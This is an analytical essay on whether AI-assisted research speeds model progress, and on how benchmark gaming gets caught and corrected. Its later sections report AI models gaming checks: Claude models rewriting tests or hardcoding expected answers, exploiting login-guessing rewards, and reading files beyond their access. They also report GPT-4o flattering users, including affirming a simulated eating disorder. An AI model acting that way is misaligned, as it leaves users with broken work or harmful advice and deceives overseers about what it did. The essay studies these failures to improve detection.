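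Neither the maintainer study nor the Remote Labor Index can confirm the doubling, because each has data from only one side of the comparison. The newest model the maintainers reviewed came out just before the faster period. The Remote Labor Index has scores only from October 2025 onwards, when agents could do almost none of its freelance projects. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent shows that usefulness grew, but without earlier scores it can't show that the growth sped up.

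Some evidence from inside the companies suggests slower progress on real work. Naam reports that the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations predicted. But task length may be a poor guide outside programming. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on jobs that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

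The scores also have more than one possible explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A doubling of the pace of growth fitted about as well as a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. dprkay thinks the pace may have reached double only recently, and acknowledges that the apparent pattern could be noise. A jump from building a bigger model would be a real improvement, but it would be little evidence of how fast research was going.

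### Delayed gains and false gains

Nostalgebraist suspects that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's scores doubled because the company came late to large-scale reasoning training. If so, less of the doubling is due to AI help. OpenAI's scores sped up similarly in 2024, and nobody credits coding agents with that, because they were not good enough then. The pace of the best scores across the industry also did not double twice, as it might have if AI help had added to the effect of reasoning training.

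METR obtained a smaller figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models. This would be expected if Anthropic was partly catching up, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own tasks is consistent with lighter tuning, but Opus 5.5's tie with GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects is not further evidence for it.

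METR's account and nostalgebraist's may both be partly right. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025 and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. Reasoning training could have started the faster progress, and AI help could then have kept it going. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each contributed, and most of the evidence that might be enough is in the redacted passages.

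If nostalgebraist is right, the gain was delayed rather than false. A delayed gain makes the model better at customers' work through a method competitors already had, while a false gain only raises the score. Asking customers whether they accept the model's work can expose a false gain, but it cannot distinguish a delayed gain from one that an automated research loop discovered.

Suppose a company introduces a research loop in the same month that it first trains its models heavily on reasoning. Benchmark scores rise twice as fast, and customers accept more of the models' work. The company could easily credit the loop and give it more computing power, even if the reasoning training had caused all of the improvement. To find out, it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the loop's changes and one without. Checking that scores keep rising at the new pace would not be enough,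 because by Cotra's reasoning AI help has to keep growing to hold a faster pace, so either cause could produce a steady rise.

### Blind acceptance on new tasks

To test for a false gain, a developer should have the people who would use the work decide whether to accept it, without knowing who or what produced it. The tasks should be work that customers or staff need done after the model's training has ended, so that the answers can't leak into training and the developer can't prepare the model for a known set of tasks. The freelance projects are private, but their format has been public since October 2025, so a company could have trained later models on similar jobs.

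The developer should draw tasks at random from incoming work, so that nobody can pick ones that suit the new model. Both the old and new models should do every task with the same tools, time and budget. Some of the submissions should come from people. Without human patches for comparison, METR would have counted the maintainers' usual strictness against the models. The Remote Labor Index also uses human work, but its evaluators know which version is the professional's, so their expectations of AI could bias their verdicts for or against the AI's work.

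With 200 tasks and acceptance rates between 40 and 50 percent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points, so a developer could detect an improvement of 10 points. Having three people judge each of the 400 pieces of work would take about 228 hours at the freelance evaluators' pace. Detecting an improvement of half a point would take nearly 80,000 tasks for each model. A developer can therefore use this check to test a new model that combines many changes, but an automated research loop cannot use it to decide which small change to keep.

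A yes or no also leaves out information that a developer can collect with little extra effort. Users should record how long they spend fixing each piece of work, because a patch with untidy formatting may need five minutes of correction, while a report built on a misread experiment may have to be redone. They should also report faults they find later, since someone who approves a floor plan after eleven minutes may discover only during construction that a door will not open.

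## How a wrong target gets corrected, and how long it takes

When a customer sends back a floor plan, the developer learns something that its own tests missed. In his May 2026 essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, the writer Tom Reed argues that AI companies need this kind of information, even if AI agents take over all of their research. He thinks an automated research loop with no customers would keep raising its scores while its models learned little that was useful outside the laboratory.

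### Practice, data and simulation

Reed is responding to a common forecast that once AI systems can do AI research on their own, they will soon build, without leaving the data centre, a superintelligence that is good at everything. He starts from the claim that models become good at what they can practise. Their abilities are very uneven. A model could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it was nowhere near able to work as a lawyer, and could still lose at tic-tac-toe. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, describes an engineer spending a week on one of them to fix a single fault in a leading model. Reed thinks that if this training gave models general skill, the companies would have demonstrated it by now.

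He adds that for most work, there is nothing to practise on. Programmers have put vast amounts of their actual work online as code, but people in other jobs have mostly left descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed's example is the game Dominion, which Claude writes about persuasively but doesn't play well.

Reed also does not think companies can simulate the missing practice, because AI researchers that do not understand a job cannot tell whether their simulation rewards doing it well. He sees a deeper difficulty too, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Buyers reveal what they want by choosing, so until a product reaches the market, the information about which version they prefer does not exist and a simulator has nothing to copy. Reed calls this point speculative and says his claim about missing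 data is partly a guess.

The usual reply is that models will become more sample-efficient, meaning they will need fewer examples to learn. Reed answers that past gains in efficiency came mostly from better data, which agrees with Patel and Han's estimate. Reed adds that efficiency can't help a model that has no examples. Another reply is that a model could keep learning after its release and learn a new job in the first few days, as people do. Reed doubts that researchers cut off from real work could develop such a model, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods.

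That last answer is weaker than the others. A company could remove everything about one programming language and one board game from a model's training data, then measure how fast the model learned them. This would help researchers tell a good learning method from a bad one, though success would not guarantee that the model could learn to run a restaurant. A model that could learn a job from ten examples would also need very little contact with customers. Even if Reed is right that models must encounter the real task, he does not show how often they must do so.

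### Fields with and without an answer key

Reed makes an exception for programming, because AI companies write a lot of software and so are their own customers. Mathematics fits the exception even better, because a program can check a formal proof and mathematicians have plenty of unsolved problems. A company can therefore train and test its models on new work without selling anything. OpenAI's models have begun to produce major new results in mathematics.

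In programming, automatic checks cover only part of what people want. Reed cites METR's study of maintainers to suggest that scores can rise while acceptance does not. But across all the models in that study, acceptance did rise, though probably more slowly than the scores.

Experiments on transfer mostly support Reed's view of practice. Researchers who trained models by reinforcement learning on one field at a time found large gains on similar tasks. Gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish in fields that needed a different pattern of reasoning. Practice on private data can also make up for a model's smaller size. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites Databricks, a data company, which trained a specialist model that writes database queries better than much larger models do.

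A commenter on *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks* guesses how much more training a model needs when it can't practise a task directly. If it trains only on olympiad problems, which have definite answers, it might need 3 to 10 times as many examples to reach a given skill at a looser task, such as judging which of two proofs is clearer, than if it practised that task directly. If that is about right, a model can still learn a skill without direct practice, but it needs more examples.

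*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking answers by rule, as developers do in mathematics and code, does not naturally extend to law, healthcare or business. It adds that the usual workaround, using a second language model to mark the answers, brings other problems, as the overly lenient judge of the freelance projects did. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) says that good reward signals also become harder to construct as models become more capable.

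Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is far more optimistic than Reed but worries about the same tasks. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* reports that he is 90 percent sure there will be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Models have nevertheless improved quickly at some work that only people can judge well. The best score on the freelance projects more than doubled between July and November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models advance only where a program can mark the answers. This does not refute Reed's conclusion, because the companies behind these models have millions of users and can buy practice data. Nobody has tried developing such a model without either.

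The freelance test also suggests that Reed overstates the shortage of data. Its makers bought samples of past work from freelancers, and a company could buy similar records for many other jobs without releasing a model. In a note, Reed accepts that a company could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras, but he expects the expense and the pace of real work to limit this approach. Such records may also go out of date. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, a response to the essay, argues that models can improve on a benchmark because its tasks stay fixed, and asks whether the economy will ever stop producing new kinds of task.

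Reed proposes correcting a wrong target through contact with voters, customers and financial results. Three episodes from early 2025 show how well and how quickly this worked.

### A leaderboard score put right in six days

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena. That site converts visitors' votes into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. If two models gave equally good answers but voters chose the livelier one 64 percent of the time, its style alone would give it a 100-point lead.

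The model that people could download was a different version from the one on the leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users quickly noticed it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style. On 8 April LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 head-to-head results. They showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference.

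LMArena then tested the public version, which AiNews reports ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AIChief (2025) dates that ranking to 11 April, six days after the launch. The direct consequences were modest. LMArena apologised, rescored the model and changed its rules, and Meta had to defend itself in public. Anyone who chose Maverick that week because of its ranking had relied on another model's score.

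Meta had not clearly cheated. Despite its title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its chat version experimental. The correction was fast because anyone could compare that version with the public one. If Meta had also released the chat version publicly, nobody could have complained about a mismatch, and voters' taste for praise and emoticons would have influenced the ranking just as much. LMArena corrected which model the score belonged to but kept votes as the target.

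### A flattering update withdrawn in five days

OpenAI made user approval a target more directly. In reinforcement learning, it scores each response with a weighted combination of several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

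A change of weights can make training encourage flattery that it previously discouraged. In a hypothetical case, flattery raises the approval signal by 1 and lowers the main signal by 0.3. If approval has a weight of 0.1 and the main signal 0.9, flattery changes the total reward by 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17, so training discourages it. If the weights become 0.3 and 0.7, the change is 0.3 − 0.21 = +0.09, and training encourages it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

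OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model also did well on its benchmarks, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained about the flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI could see the problem in their feedback and its own monitoring. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, so the whole episode lasted roughly five days.

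ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the possible harm was large. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had encouraged anger and impulsive actions as well as flattering people. In a test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests and said that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good.

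Users' ratings of single replies had favoured the flattering model, and their complaints led to its correction after they had used it for a few days and compared their experiences. It also helped that the fault was obvious and that OpenAI had a better model ready to restore. A model only slightly more flattering than that one might have passed the same user trial and drawn too few complaints to be withdrawn.

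### Code written to satisfy the tests

Anthropic found a less visible fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. During reinforcement learning, the model had earned rewards by making programming tests pass. Anthropic reported at launch that after several attempts at a general solution failed, the model sometimes changed the tests or wrote code that just returned the tests' expected values. Such code can pass every test but fail on other inputs.

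User testing had missed the behaviour, which was rare in normal use. Anthropic found it with classifiers, programs that searched training records for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic had only partly fixed the problem by launch, so it advised customers to instruct the model to write general solutions and to watch for signs that it was treating tests as special cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 followed in May. For both, Anthropic repaired exploitable environments, brought the environments' instructions closer to what they rewarded, and trained human reviewers to spot cheating. It also ran new tests for cheating throughout training. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote expected answers into its code 69 percent less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 did so 67 percent less often. The table gives cheating rates on four of the measures.

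| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Claude Opus 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that invite cheating, judged by a classifier | 44 | 4 | 9 |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23 | 12 | 13 |
| Impossible tasks, no special instruction | 78 | 51 | 51 |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80 | 7 | 19 |

The instruction made no useful difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the impossible tasks, so customers who followed Anthropic's advice may have had little protection in the hardest cases. The newer models responded much better to the instruction.

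The size of the improvement depends on the measure. For Sonnet 4, the cheating rate measured by the classifier fell by about nine-tenths, but the rate measured by hidden tests only halved. The new models may have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating the classifier detected while still writing code too narrow to pass the hidden tests. Hidden tests can also fail honest but incomplete solutions, which would keep that rate from falling very far. Anthropic also had to correct its measurement of the repair. It first reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5 percent of impossible tasks when told not to, then revised the figure to 19 percent.

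The repair was still incomplete a year later. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems without the instruction and 20 percent with it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model. These problems may differ from those in the table, so small differences from the table's rates mean little.

Anthropic has not published a total for the effort or harm involved. The work included new monitoring and changes to the environments for at least one generation of models. Some customers presumably got programs that worked only on their tests. OpenAI could end its problem by restoring an old model, but Anthropic had to train a new one because the fault came from the same training that made its model good at programming.

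### What revenue can and cannot correct

Sales played no visible part in these corrections. Visitors to a voting site, annoyed users and a search of training records revealed the faults before sales figures could have. Wei Dai's outermost loop is better suited to slower and larger failures. A company can win a first sale with an inflated score, but customers who can measure results will eventually stop paying for a model that does not do their work. Revenue is harder to fake for long than a benchmark score because customers have to keep paying.

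The result is hard to interpret because revenue also moves with prices, advertising, rivals and old contracts. A company can remove some of this confusion with a randomised trial. It could keep 10,000 subscribers on the old model and give 10,000 others the new one, with the same price and advertising. If 4 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second cancelled within a month, the 1-percentage-point difference would be more than three times its standard error of about 0.3. That would be good evidence that the new model was causing more people to cancel. But the trial would take a month, and in that time an automated research loop could build many more changes on top of the bad one.

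Random assignment does not help if customers pay for the wrong thing. People who enjoy flattery may be less likely to cancel, in which case the flattering model would win the trial. The danger is greatest where customers cannot judge the work, as when someone asks for medical or legal advice and gets a confident but wrong answer. The voters on Chatbot Arena and the users in OpenAI's trial expressed real preferences that still misled, although Reed treats the customer as the one test that cannot mislead. Goodhart's law also applies to customers' approval once a company trains on it.

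### When the correction comes late or not at all

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fault could have lasted much longer if Anthropic had relied on customers to report it. A user who sees every test pass and has no reason to read the code will be satisfied. If the program fails weeks later, the user may blame the specification or a colleague's change. No visible failure prompted the fresh attempt that Carlsmith describes, so Anthropic had to inspect how the model had passed the tests.

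A correction can also arrive after the developer has trained the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model cheated successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. But some environments meant to teach it computer use had accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and related cheating appeared in environments it had not trained on. Anthropic checked every environment of this kind and removed the faulty ones for later training runs, but Fable 5.1 had already learned from them.

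Some problems take even longer to find. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a serious incident in test records from that January. After an outside partner found Fable 5.1 reading files it should not have been able to reach, the partner discovered that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Anthropic says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

Faster research makes such delays more harmful. If a company trains a new model every three months and needs three months to notice a fault, one successor may inherit it. If AI agents shorten the interval between models to six weeks but customers still take three months to notice, two successors may inherit it. Within the research loop, the fault can affect many more changes. Karpathy's agent kept about ten changes a day. At that rate, a loop would adopt about 50 changes during the five days of the GPT-4o episode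 and about 900 in three months. A real loop would run short of good ideas well before then, but it would have used the wrong score to select every change it kept.

If the company never releases the model, the delay can last indefinitely. Its own staff can correct some errors, as Reed's exception for programming implies. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of its models, and found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it checked. Programmers at such a company would also notice if a new model wrote worse code. Few of them would use it to plan a building or advise a patient, so a loop could make the model worse at that work for months before anyone there had a reason to find out.
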